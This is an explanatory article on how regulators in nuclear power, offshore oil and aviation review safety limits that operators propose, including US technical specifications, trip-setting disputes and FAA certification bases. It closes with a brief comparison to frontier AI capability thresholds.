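# How regulators review safety limits that operators propose in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and what could carry over to AI capability thresholds

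## What it means for an operator to propose a limit and a regulator to accept it

In several hazardous industries, companies draft their own safety limits and a government regulator then decides whether to accept them. An applicant for a licence to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must propose technical specifications, the operating limits and conditions that will attach to the licence. A company with an oil platform in British waters must write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough for the work planned there. An aircraft manufacturer agrees with the aviation regulator on a certification basis, the set of rules that a new type of aircraft must meet, and then has to show that the design meets them.

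The general word for such a company is operator. American nuclear lawyers say licensee, British safety law uses dutyholder, and people in aviation usually say applicant or manufacturer. The *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, uses "operator" for any person or organisation that applies for permission to carry on a nuclear activity or is responsible for its safety. It distinguishes this meaning from control room staff.

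### Limits, trip settings, margins and criteria

Suppose a pressure cooker's pot would burst at about 5 bar above the surrounding air pressure. Because pots vary and seals wear, the maker decides that the pressure must never exceed 3 bar. This is the safety limit. A safety limit is a value of a measured quantity that the user must not exceed, because beyond it a protective barrier, here the steel and its seal, can no longer be relied on. The maker also fits a valve that opens automatically at 2 bar. That pressure is the trip setting, the value at which protection acts automatically to keep the pressure from reaching the limit. The safety margin is the 2 bar between the limit and the bursting point.

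A buyer cannot tell from these pressures how many burst pots the maker would tolerate. A risk acceptance criterion is the highest level of risk, often a probability per year or per hour, at which the maker or a government allows an activity. For example, either might accept one burst in ten million uses but not one in ten thousand.

US nuclear law has the same parts under different names. The *Technical specifications* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations defines safety limits for reactors as limits on important process variables that are necessary to protect the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. The trip setting is called a "limiting safety system setting", and the operator must choose it so that automatic action corrects the fault before the variable passes the safety limit. An operator that finds its automatic protection not working must take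 appropriate action, which may or may not include a shutdown. An operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), look for the cause, and wait for the NRC's authorisation before restarting. The IAEA would reserve the word "limit" for values like the safety limit, where going over brings something like a legal sanction. It recommends another term, such as "reference level", for a value that only prompts an investigation or a report.

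Margins exist partly because the people who calculate a limit are unsure of their inputs. The *Glossary of terms* that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for the draft 2026 edition of its assessment principles describes a conservative analysis as one whose models, data and assumptions should give a result on the safe side of the best estimate. The size of the margin depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how much the safety case relies on it. An operator that learns more about its plant can therefore argue for a smaller margin without making the plant any stronger, and much of the argument between operators and regulators is about such reductions.

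Turning a safety criterion into a limit requires a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's website about an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, gives an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Cockpit instruments can't measure that probability, so engineers have to work out which measurable loads, speeds and component failure rates correspond to it. The IAEA calls a limit on the dose or risk to a person a primary limit, and a limit on a measurable quantity that a model links to it a derived limit. Anyone who keeps to the derived limit may assume that they have also kept to the primary one, but that assumption is only as reliable as the model.

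### What a regulator can do with a proposal

Official terms for a regulator's agreement vary. The IAEA uses "approval" for nearly any consent short of a formal authorisation. In *Permissioning and licensing*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists four forms that its permission for dangerous work can take: a consent, a licence, a letter of conclusion, or acceptance of a safety case or report. Whatever the label, a regulator has five options. The last column of the table shows who has to defend the limit if it turns out to be wrong, not who pays damages, which depends on national law.

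| What the regulator does | What it has decided | Who must defend a wrong limit |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the proposal for information | Nothing in advance | The operator alone |
| Accepts it | That the operator's case meets the legal test | The operator, which stays responsible for the content; the regulator only for the quality of its assessment |
| Approves it | That a specific limit or design binds as written | The operator, together with the regulator that fixed the value |
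| Certifies compliance | That the design meets rules already in force | The manufacturer for its design and evidence; the regulator for the rules and for its finding |
| Replaces it with a rule of its own | What the limit shall be | The regulator for the value; the operator for keeping to it |

American rules on process hazards, as they stood in 2012, come close to the first row. Hopkins, an Australian scholar of industrial accidents, points out in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012) that US refineries and chemical plants already had to analyse their hazards in much the same way as a British or Australian company writing a safety case. But no US regulator evaluated the plan and passed judgment on it before work began, so a bad plan could stay in force until an inspection or an accident exposed it.

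HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* explains that the operator or owner of every offshore installation must submit a safety case, and that the installation may not operate unless the regulator accepts it. The regulator can refuse, or it can press for something better. Hopkins describes how, when an operator proposes to rely on a plainly inadequate standard, a regulator can challenge it to adopt the best international one. The safety case nevertheless remains the operator's document. Where the law also puts a general duty of care on the operator, the operator cannot defend itself by pointing to a poor hazard identification exercise that missed hazards a reasonable operator would have found. By the same reasoning, the regulator's acceptance ought to give the operator little protection after an accident.

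When a regulator approves a proposed limit, the operator is bound by that specific number. A guide for fuel reprocessing plants from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed American reactors before the NRC, describes the process. The applicant proposes the specifications, and AEC staff review them and modify them as necessary. The specifications then become part of the licence, and nobody may change them without the Commission's prior approval. An operator that later finds a better value must keep using the old one until the regulator agrees to the change. The operator still has overall responsibility for the plant, but it can fairly say that the regulator examined the figure, perhaps altered it, and then prohibited any other.

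In certification, the regulator decides a narrower question, whether the product meets existing rules. The manufacturer is responsible for any faulty tests, but the regulator has to explain why it did not notice them. If the tests were sound but the rule was too weak, a fully compliant aircraft can still be unsafe, and the people who wrote or agreed the rule have to answer for it. As for replacement, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the NRC to include any additional technical specifications it finds appropriate, so one reactor licence can contain both limits that the company devised and limits that the regulator imposed.

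### Goal-setting and prescriptive regulation

Prescriptive rules specify the means, such as a wall thickness or an interval between inspections, whereas goal-setting rules specify the result and require the operator to choose the means and show that they achieve it. Operators propose limits under both kinds of rule, but their proposals matter far more under goal-setting rules.

British offshore law moved from the first style to the second after the explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. Mansfield (1992) described the aim as safety measures that were fit for their purpose and that operators would keep improving as techniques and experience advanced. Allison (1995), then the head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, called the change "a radical shift". Some prescription remains, though. Once an operator has named a technical standard in its safety case, the regulator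 can enforce it like any other rule, and governments still prescribe some things directly, such as which incidents an operator must report. Hopkins considers the belief that safety cases do away with prescription a specifically American misconception. According to the trade magazine E&P, a position paper from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore structures, also argued for combining the two styles.

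A dispute over relief valves shows how the two styles differ. In late 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, proposed to fine BP $87 million for failing to make certain risk reductions at its Texas City refinery, where there had already been a disaster. Part of the dispute concerned relief valves, which release excess pressure from process vessels. The American Petroleum Institute had issued a performance standard for them as a recommended practice. BP's lawyers replied that a recommended practice was not mandatory, and the company offered to follow it for new valves only. Hopkins argues that this reply would have been useless under a general duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain. A court would then have asked whether BP had done all that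 was reasonably practicable, whatever the status of the document.

Hopkins favours safety cases, and this argument is a prediction about courts. But prescription does have a weakness, because an operator can leave a known hazard alone when no rule squarely covers it. Goal-setting has the opposite problem. "Reasonably practicable" has no fixed meaning, so the regulator needs staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one.

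### Why operators go first, and what worries people about it

The most obvious reason for operators to propose limits is that they have the drawings, the test results and the engineers, and they see the plant every day. But the regulator then has to work from the operator's figures. According to the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training manual from the US regulator, the NRC, if the safety analysis (the calculations and tests behind the limits) uses a maximum reactor coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the technical specifications will carry a limit of 1,325. A mistake in the analysis therefore ends up in the limit unless a reviewer catches it. Hopkins thinks that assessment becomes a rubber stamp unless the regulator has real expertise, and that the regulator's staff must be able to talk to a company's risk managers as equals, which means paying those staff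 much more than regulators usually do.

Designs also differ. Even the NRC's standard specifications for one manufacturer's boiling-water reactors put many values in brackets, because the right figure depends on the plant. A single national number would be too strict for some sites and too loose for others, and new technology would make it obsolete. But an operator that sets its own limit is tempted to match it to what it already does. At Texas City, OSHA maintained that the valve standard was recognised and generally accepted good engineering practice. BP's second argument was that the standard could not be generally accepted, because existing valves at most American refineries did not comply with it. By that reasoning, an industry could stop a standard from applying by not complying with it. An English court was stricter in a 1982 case that Hopkins cites. It found that common practice did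 not settle the matter, because a safer method might have been reasonably practicable.

The remaining reason is to keep companies responsible for safety. If the state writes the limits, a company may come to think of safety as obedience and stop looking for dangers that the rules omit. James Watson, the director of the US offshore regulator in 2012, used this argument to defend his agency's plan to carry out very few audits: "The last thing we want to do is manage these companies." Hopkins took this as a sign that the agency did not mean to engage with companies as a working safety case regime requires. One can agree with Watson that regulators should not manage companies and still want an outsider to read the companies' plans.

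The obvious objection to letting operators propose limits is that they earn money from production and pay for the precautions, while workers and neighbours bear much of the risk. American critics told Hopkins that safety cases let employers choose their own risk acceptance criteria and impose risks that employees might not accept under stricter rules. Hopkins answers that in high-hazard industries "reasonably practicable" has come to mean following good industry practice, so employers do not choose the criteria themselves. That is reassuring only as far as industry practice is good, and BP's argument about the valves gives some reason to doubt that it always is.

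He also gives an example of a safety case that no external regulator had seen. It covered the British air force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The safety case had failed to identify the hazards that caused the crash, and officials had approved it internally at a "customer acceptance conference". The official review of the accident called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". This extreme case is evidence for having an independent reader, but it doesn't show how much a reader who depends on the operator's data would have caught.

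### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks in AI

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models have begun to set limits of a kind for themselves. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. A developer might set one at the point where a model could give someone with ordinary scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Crossing a threshold breaks the developer's promise only if the developer then fails to do what it said. A safety framework is the document that contains the thresholds, the methods for measuring them and the planned responses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that sixteen companies had promised to publish one before the AI Action Summit and that four had done so by the time of writing: Anthropic, OpenAI,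 Google DeepMind and Magic. The thresholds mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of a model to act autonomously. They are different from risk acceptance criteria. In the paper's illustrative safety case, the criterion is a probability of one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least a thousand deaths, and the developer argues that a model below certain capability levels meets it.

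People compare AI capability thresholds with industrial safety limits because in both cases the company that creates the hazard proposes the limit. The AI developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests and sees the results first, much as a reactor company does when it drafts its technical specifications. Laws now require some of the largest developers to put their thresholds in writing, which leaves public authorities with a document that a company has drafted about its own hazard.

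## Limits derived from a safety analysis: US nuclear technical specifications

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an applicant for a nuclear plant operating licence to propose technical specifications, which include the plant's safety limits, and to attach a summary of the reasons for them, which the industry calls the bases. The specifications must follow from the safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant and calculates what each fault or accident it must withstand would do to the fuel, the pipes and the containment building. The approved specifications are part of the licence, so an operator that breaks one has broken its licence.

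The bases have a weaker status than the specifications. According to the NRC training manual, an operator may revise them without a licence amendment unless the change raises a safety question that the NRC has not reviewed. The manual still instructs trainees to read the bases before settling any question about a specification.

Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires applicants to provide whatever technical specifications the Atomic Energy Commission needs to find that a plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The present rule dates from December 1968, when the Commission told applicants to concentrate on items directly related to the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. Where an older licence had no designated specifications, the rule treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications, which makes every descriptive detail in it binding.

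### What the specifications contain

The rule lists safety limits and trip settings first. There are few of them, but exceeding a safety limit has the heaviest consequence, because the reactor must then stay shut down until the NRC authorises a restart. The operator must also report the event in writing, investigate the cause and keep the records of that investigation for three years.

Most of the text consists of limiting conditions for operation, the lowest levels of equipment or performance at which the plant may run. The rule requires such a condition for anything that meets one of four criteria:

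- instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the boundary around the reactor coolant
- a variable, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point
- equipment that the accident analysis relies on to work
- anything that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for safety

The middle two criteria tie the specifications to the analysis. If an engineer assumes that a tank holds a certain volume of water when an accident begins, the operator must keep at least that volume in the tank. Equipment that meets none of the criteria can be removed from the licence. Many operators keep such items, including fire suppression systems, in a separate manual that they can change without asking for an amendment.

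An operator can fail to meet a limiting condition without doing anything wrong, since pumps break and need maintenance. The specifications give it a fixed time to repair the fault or take some other measure. If that time runs out and no other provision applies, the NRC's standard text gives the operator one hour to prepare a shutdown, partly so that it can warn the people who run the electricity grid. The operator must bring a reactor from full power to a cold state within 37 hours, including that first hour.

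Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant still meets its limits. Design features are materials and geometric arrangements that would significantly affect safety if altered. Administrative controls cover organisation, procedures, record-keeping, audits and reports.

### The pressure limit of a pressurised-water reactor

A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid at around 300 degrees Celsius. The vessel and pipes that hold this water are also a barrier against the release of radioactivity if the metal cladding around the fuel fails. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) explains the pressure limit for reactors built by Westinghouse, the American company whose pressurised-water design is the most common in the United States.

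The design pressure is 2,500 pounds per square inch absolute (psia), measured from a vacuum. The engineering code for the reactor vessel allows a brief excursion to 110 per cent of design pressure, and a separate code for the piping, valves and fittings allows 120 per cent. The limit uses the lower allowance, which gives 2,750 psia. The specifications list it as 2,735 psig (gauge) because plant gauges read pressure above that of the atmosphere, which is about 15 pounds per square inch.

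The trip setting is much lower. In the standard specifications, the reactor shuts down automatically when pressure reaches 2,385 psig, and the operator must treat an instrument channel as faulty if a test finds its setting above 2,396 psig. Both values are in brackets, which means a plant's own may differ.

| Pressure (psig) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,385 | Nominal trip setting (standard value) |
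| 2,396 | Highest trip setting that a test may find |
| 2,485 | Design pressure |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |
| about 3,110 | Pressure test before the first fuel loading |

Instrument error accounts for only a small part of the 350 psi between the trip setting and the safety limit. Pressure keeps rising briefly after the trip because the control rods take a few seconds to fall and the fuel is still hot. Engineers therefore size the safety valves by calculating a severe case, in which the plant suddenly loses the electrical load on its turbine and the reactor does not trip directly as a result. They also assume that six systems that normally help hold the pressure down, including the relief valves and the water spray, do not operate. These assumptions build a good deal of margin into the calculation before anyone compares its result with the limit.

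The required response depends on the state of the plant. If pressure passes 2,735 psig while the reactor is at power or starting up, the operator has one hour to bring the pressure back within the limit and shut the reactor down. If the reactor is already shut down, the operator has five minutes to reduce the pressure, because a cooler vessel is less ductile and could crack more easily. The specifications do not require the operator to cool the plant further then, since uneven cooling would add to the stress on the metal. The bases state that exceeding the limit may cause immediate failure. This is cautious, since the same components withstood 125 per cent of design pressure in a test before the plant opened, but that test is weak evidence about a vessel that is decades older and has absorbed years of radiation.

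A second safety limit protects the fuel and rests on a statistical criterion. There must be at least a 95 per cent probability, at a 95 per cent confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod avoids the point where a film of steam forms on its surface and the cladding overheats. No instrument can observe this directly, so the applicant converts the criterion into a set of curves showing the allowed combinations of power, pressure and temperature, which the control room can measure.

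### How the NRC reviews a proposal

An operator that already has a licence changes a specification by applying for a licence amendment. NRC staff first decide whether the application is complete enough to docket, which means entering it on the formal record and starting the review. They send the operator written questions, called requests for additional information, and then write a safety evaluation explaining why they accept or reject the proposal. The steps for a new reactor are similar but involve much more work.

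In 2020 the NRC staff evaluated the proposed specifications for a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. They checked the proposal against the regulations, the standard specifications and the accident analysis elsewhere in the application, and looked for a technical justification wherever NuScale departed from the standard text. They found that the section on how often to run certain tests contained no intervals. NuScale had put the initial intervals in a table in its safety analysis, and a future operator will have to copy them into the document that governs the tests. Much of this kind of review is checking for consistency, which can catch a limit that does not match the analysis, but the other specialists who review the analysis chapters have to find errors in the analysis itself.

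Operators have often complained that the staff's questions go too far. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, compiled twenty grievances in an October 2008 draft. According to NEI, Entergy, the operator of the Palisades plant in Michigan, had modified a sump in the containment building and asked only to update the wording of a test to match. The staff asked about flying debris, jets of escaping water, structural design and strainer performance. Entergy answered because it needed the amendment to keep operating. In another case, an operator sought a small increase in power, and the staff asked it to show that the plant could withstand 16 hours without outside electricity instead of four.

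These accounts come from one side, and two of the technical disputes look different in light of the NRC's concerns. The operator of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama calculated that a falling control rod would deposit 234 calories per gram in the fuel. The limit in the plant's licensing documents was 280, but the NRC staff insisted on 230, a figure that came from a staff paper in an industry journal and from unpublished internal documents. NEI objected that operators should be able to rely on published criteria. By the time NEI wrote, the NRC had put 230 into its official review guidance. The complaint about procedure was fair, since applicants can't design to a limit they can't look up. But the old limit was evidently out of date, and a reviewer who applied it would have accepted a result that the NRC no longer considered safe.

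The other dispute concerned emergency diesel generators. The specifications typically let their frequency vary by 2 per cent either side of 60 hertz, but operators had usually analysed only the nominal value, so the licence often allowed a range that nobody had shown to be safe throughout. Inspectors at several plants wanted either an analysis of the extremes or a narrower range. Industry answered that engineers normally work with nominal values and that plant procedures forbid running the generators at the extremes for long.

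When an operator applies for an amendment, the NRC publishes a notice offering the public an opportunity to request a hearing. A person who can show a sufficient interest may submit specific objections to the application, called contentions. Legal and technical judges from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel decide any admissible contentions, separately from the NRC staff.

The NRC's new rules for these hearings, published on 3 November 2026, apply to proceedings it announces from 3 December. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026) describes three tracks. The standard track is for complex matters, such as a licence for a reactor whose design the NRC has not approved before. Most amendments will follow the focused track, and those that adopt a change already approved for the whole industry will follow the expedited track. The NRC expects standard and focused hearings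 to take roughly 11 to 13.5 months and expedited hearings to take less than six. News reports gave 18, 12 and six months for the three tracks, apparently because the tracks are linked to licensing reviews of about those lengths.

The timing of the hearing matters more than its length. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that a hearing will begin as soon as practicable after the judges admit a challenger's contention, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, said the hearing will never be the step that holds up the process. Challengers must now identify the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether the application is inadequate or leaves something out. After a set date, anyone who raises a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

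The NRC says the rule does not change its safety standards or the threshold for admitting contentions, and it dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers. But a challenger may now have to argue before the staff have published their evaluation, and will find it harder to raise any weakness the evaluation reveals after the set date. The NRC says the change lets it meet the deadlines of a 2025 presidential order on nuclear licensing while preserving hearing rights. How well it preserves them will depend on how often the staff find weaknesses after the set date.

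### How one plant's limit becomes a shared default

For the earliest American reactors, each company wrote the specifications for its own plant. These varied so much that operators and inspectors interpreted similar requirements differently. In the 1970s the NRC began issuing standard specifications for each manufacturer's design. It then worked with the industry on an improved version, whose first major revision appeared in 1995. An operator may propose something different, but a proposal that follows the standard text is easier to defend and quicker to review.

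Topical reports also let the NRC review a method of analysis once for use at many plants. A manufacturer or a group of plant owners writes a report justifying a calculation or a change. Once the NRC approves it, any operator can cite the report if the operator shows that the conditions of the approval hold at its own plant. When the conclusion would change the standard specifications, an industry committee called the Technical Specifications Task Force submits a formal proposal, known in the industry as a traveler.

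The NRC's *Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements* (2006) shows the sequence. Owners of reactors built by Combustion Engineering, another American manufacturer, thought that one hour was too short to prepare a shutdown after certain double failures. In a topical report, they argued that an abrupt shutdown has its own risks and that allowing a few more hours for repairs could be safer. The NRC approved the report in July 2004, and the task force turned it into a traveler that August. The operator would have four hours to restore one high-pressure emergency cooling train if both were out of service, 24 hours to restore one low-pressure train if both were out, and eight hours instead of one for a defective containment.

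In July 2006 NRC staff published a model safety evaluation and a model application, and gave the public 30 days to comment. If the NRC went ahead, each operator would still apply separately and confirm that the model fitted its reactor. After one thorough review, the staff would mostly check that the same reasoning applied to later applications. An operator that wanted significant variations could not use this shorter process.

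Shared defaults save much repeated work and let a small operator benefit from an analysis it could not have afforded, but a mistake in a default would reach every plant that adopted it. The NRC has reconsidered some travelers after approving them. According to NEI, it approved one on direct-current power supplies in December 2000 and raised new concerns in 2006. It approved another, on the state in which a plant may remain while making repairs, in March 2006. Two plants obtained amendments on that basis before the staff changed their position and refused the same change to others. NEI wanted any such reversal to go through a formal process with industry participation. That request is reasonable, although the NRC would have had to keep approving a change it doubted until the process was complete.

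### The dispute over trip settings

In the 2000s the NRC and the industry argued for years over how far a trip setting must be from the value it protects. A safety analysis assumes that the reactor will trip by the time a variable reaches a certain value, called the analytical limit. Because instruments are imperfect, the operator sets the trip some distance below that limit. Technicians can detect some instrument errors, such as drift in the electronics, when they test the channel, but not others, such as the error that an accident's heat would cause in a sensor.

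Suppose the analytical limit is 100, the testable error may be as large as 3 and the hidden error as large as 4. Independent errors seldom reach their maximum together, so engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5, and the operator sets the trip at 95. The operator also needs an allowable value, the highest setting that a test may find before the channel counts as faulty. One method subtracts the hidden error from the analytical limit, which gives 96. Another, known as Method 3 in the industry's standard practice, adds the testable error to the trip setting, which gives 98.

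Now suppose a technician finds the trip at 97. The channel passes under Method 3, but a hidden error of 4 could delay the trip until 101, past the point that the safety analysis assumed. NRC staff objected to Method 3 for this reason. The industry answered that protection came from the setting of 95, which included the full allowance for error, and that technicians would return the instrument to that setting after each test. NEI sent the NRC a technical paper defending its position in December 2003 and an independent review of that paper a year later. The NRC says it declined to review either one.

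The staff then considered what a test result shows about the instrument itself. An operator might set the trip at 90 to leave extra room and later find it at 95.5. That is on the safe side of either allowable value, but the instrument has moved by 5.5 when its designers expected no more than 3. It may be faulty, and it could move further before the next test. In August 2006 the NRC issued RIS 2006-17, which set out its staff's position on how operators should judge such results. This was guidance, which does not bind operators in the way a regulation does. But when the Monticello plant in Minnesota applied for a power increase in 2008, the staff told its owner that they would not accept the application for review without a commitment to follow the guidance. NEI complained, reasonably, that this made the guidance a requirement in practice.

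In a May 2008 memorandum, the staff concluded that every automatic function in the specifications that deals with an expected fault or a design-basis accident could count as a limiting safety system setting. An expected fault is one that engineers anticipate at least once in a plant's life, while a design-basis accident is a rarer event that the plant must be able to withstand. NEI replied that the rule's requirement to protect safety limits covered only expected faults, and that the staff had changed the rule's meaning without public participation or a cost analysis.

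The rule defines these settings as those for automatic devices on "variables having significant safety functions", which is broad enough for the staff's reading. The next sentence requires the operator to choose a setting that makes the device act before a safety limit is exceeded, but only where the variable has a safety limit. The word "where" suggests that some of the settings protect no safety limit, so the staff had the better argument about which devices the rule covers. NEI's argument was stronger on the duty to protect safety limits, which applies to fewer devices.

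The dispute ended in a compromise in May 2010, when the NRC made the fourth revision of an industry traveler, TSTF-493, available for operators to adopt. Under its notes, a technician who finds a channel outside a preset tolerance must establish that it is working properly before returning it to service, and must reset it close to the required setting. The notes cover emergency cooling functions as well as reactor trips. The compromise gave the staff the check on drifting instruments it had wanted and the industry a single agreed text. Operators also gained the option to move the trip settings out of the specifications and into a document they control, provided they calculate the settings by a method the NRC has approved.

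NuScale's specifications follow the second arrangement. The NRC approves the method and the operator maintains the current numbers, so the operator can recalculate a setting without seeking an amendment each time. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would make a similar shift by letting operators with an approved programme for checking their computer models change some analysis methods without prior review.

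### Operating limits under a British nuclear site licence

British nuclear operators also derive their limits from a safety analysis, but fewer of the limits need the regulator's approval. Condition 23, a standard condition in every nuclear site licence, requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must identify the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety. These are called operating rules, and the licensee must comply with them at all times.

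ONR, the British nuclear regulator, can specify which operating rules the licensee must submit for approval, and the licensee cannot then change those without ONR's agreement. The licensee must also follow its other operating rules, but it can revise them through its own procedures for changing a safety case, which ONR inspects. A British operator with a better analysis may therefore be able to change a limit where an American one would have to apply for a licence amendment. But unlike the British public under Condition 23, Americans get a published limit and a notice inviting them to request a hearing before it changes.

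## Agreeing the rules for one aircraft: the certification basis

Aircraft manufacturers have less room than reactor operators to argue with their regulator about the value of a limit, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already written the standards. The rules for airliners, in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, range from the strength of the wing to the colour of the exterior lights. For each new type, the manufacturer and the FAA agree which version of each rule applies, what to do where the rules do not fit the design, and which tests and calculations will count as proof of compliance.

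### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer starts by applying for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. Under section 21.17, the design must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The FAA numbers every amendment to Part 25, so the FAA and the manufacturer can specify exactly which text they mean. Boeing applied to certify its 787-8 airliner in March 2003. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the aircraft's batteries lists Amendments 25-1 to 25-117, except for two sections that stayed at 25-115.

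A fixed date gives the manufacturer a stable target, but an application for an airliner normally lasts only five years. A manufacturer that needs longer can ask for an extension, and must then meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before it receives the certificate. The 787 took more than eight years. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the 787's final certification basis included the rules up to Amendment 25-119 and four later amendments, with some exceptions. It also included special conditions on the batteries and 13 other subjects. Special conditions are extra rules for features that the existing rules did not foresee.

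The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, by a test, a calculation or both. A checklist lists the method for each rule, and a certification plan gives the details for a major system. The FAA approved Boeing's first plan for the 787's electrical power system in December 2005. It approved a revised plan in January 2007 and told the company to go ahead. The manufacturer's judgment matters most at this stage, because a poor test can let a poor design through even when the rule is sound.

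FAA staff once handled disagreements in conversation and by letter, and some were discovered only late in a project. They now use issue papers. According to the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), issue paper G-1 lists the certification basis and justifies the choice of each amendment, and G-2 contains the compliance checklist. Others deal with single questions, most often an unusual method of compliance. Routine matters that follow published guidance do not need an issue paper.

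The FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2010) describes four stages. An FAA engineer writes down the question and its background, and then adds the agency's position. The applicant replies in a letter, which the FAA usually copies into the paper word for word. The two sides repeat this exchange as needed, and then the FAA writes a conclusion. If they cannot agree, FAA managers decide. The applicant must meet the requirements in the conclusion to get approval, although it can appeal or ask the FAA to reopen the paper.

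Under section 21.21, the FAA issues the certificate if the design meets the applicable rules, or makes up for any rule it doesn't meet with something equally safe. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so it can refuse a design that meets every written rule, but only if someone notices the danger.

### Speeds, weights and inspection intervals

Applicants base operating limits on their own tests. The FAA often sets the margin as a ratio, and the applicant supplies the number it multiplies. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the Javelin, a small two-seat jet, apply this approach to takeoff. If an engine fails on the runway and the pilot continues, the aircraft must reach a speed known as V2 before it is 35 feet above the ground. The applicant selects V2, but it must be at least 1.2 times the stalling speed and at least 1.1 times the lowest speed at which a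 pilot can control the aircraft with one engine out.

Suppose flight tests put the stalling speed at 100 knots and the minimum control speed at 95. The two ratios give minimums of 120 and 104.5 knots, so the applicant may choose any V2 from 120 knots up, as long as the aircraft also climbs steeply enough at that speed. The applicant must use procedures that pilots of average skill can carry out consistently, and must show that a pilot who raises the nose 5 knots too early with an engine out will not need more runway than the published distance for an engine failure. Weight limits come from similar tests. The applicant must show that the aircraft meets the climb requirements at weights that vary with the airport's altitude and temperature.

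Sometimes the FAA sets no ratio and leaves more to the applicant. In 2016 Lufthansa Technik, a German maintenance company, wanted to fit large glass panels in the cabin of a Boeing 747-8 for a head of state. The FAA's proposed *Special Conditions* (2016) would have required the company to define how and how often to inspect the fastenings. It could use data from the adhesive's maker or, if necessary, its own tests.

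Once the FAA has approved these figures, the speed and weight limits go into the flight manual, and federal rules forbid pilots to exceed them. The mandatory inspection intervals go into a section of the maintenance instructions that airlines must follow. As with a reactor's limits, any change needs the regulator's approval.

### Three ways to depart from the written rule

A special condition adds a rule (section 21.16), an equivalent safety finding accepts a substitute for one (section 21.21), and an exemption excuses the applicant from one (Part 11 of the same Title).

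| | Special condition | Equivalent safety finding | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The rules do not adequately cover a novel or unusual feature | The design does not meet the letter of a rule | The design will not meet a rule |
| Who starts it | FAA engineers, though an applicant may propose a copy of an earlier one | The applicant | The applicant, by petition |
| The case to make | The FAA must explain why the rules fall short; the applicant must then meet the condition | Other features make the design as safe as the rule intends | An exemption would serve the public interest and would not harm safety |
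| Public comment | Yes, usually before the condition takes effect | No; the FAA explains its finding in a public memorandum | Yes, usually on a published summary of the petition |

The FAA may not use a special condition to raise its standards generally. The condition can contain only what is needed to make the novel feature as safe as the existing rules intend. Even when a manufacturer offers to comply voluntarily, the FAA issues the condition so that the certification basis records exactly what applied.

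A passenger suite, a single seat with walls on all sides, can involve all three, according to the FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), which warns applicants about recurring problems. A suite with a door may need an exemption from the rule on doors between passengers and exits. If high walls block the passenger's view of the exits, the FAA may add special conditions on alerting, oxygen and fire protection. Some airlines want a movable divider so that a couple in neighbouring suites can share the space. The usual exemption does not cover that arrangement, and the applicant needs an equivalent safety finding.

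### When a special condition keeps coming back

Legally, a special condition applies to one applicant and one type of aircraft. On the day the FAA published its proposal for Lufthansa Technik's glass panels, it published a nearly identical notice for an American company making the same change to the same model. Each notice had its own docket and comment deadline.

The FAA shortens the process for special conditions that it issues repeatedly. It put the Javelin's conditions into force before asking for comments, reasoning that earlier versions had drawn no substantive ones. An applicant that wants to fit inflatable seat restraints can now write a letter asking for the conditions that others have received, usually without a new issue paper. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for 787 seats with large plastic panels repeated an earlier decision to require such conditions of every applicant that fitted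 these seats. Those conditions are still on the 2026 list and have become a general rule in practice, but the FAA has not put them through formal rulemaking.

Some special conditions later become general rules. In its *Special Conditions* (2007) on the 787's structure and flight controls, the FAA proposed requirements for the interaction of systems and structures. The 787's computers affect the loads on its airframe, so engineers must consider what happens to the structure when a computer fails. Section 25.302, a general rule, now covers this subject, so applicants with similar designs no longer need special conditions for it. Similarly, when the FAA uses the same issue paper on many projects, it considers the policy mature enough to publish as guidance.

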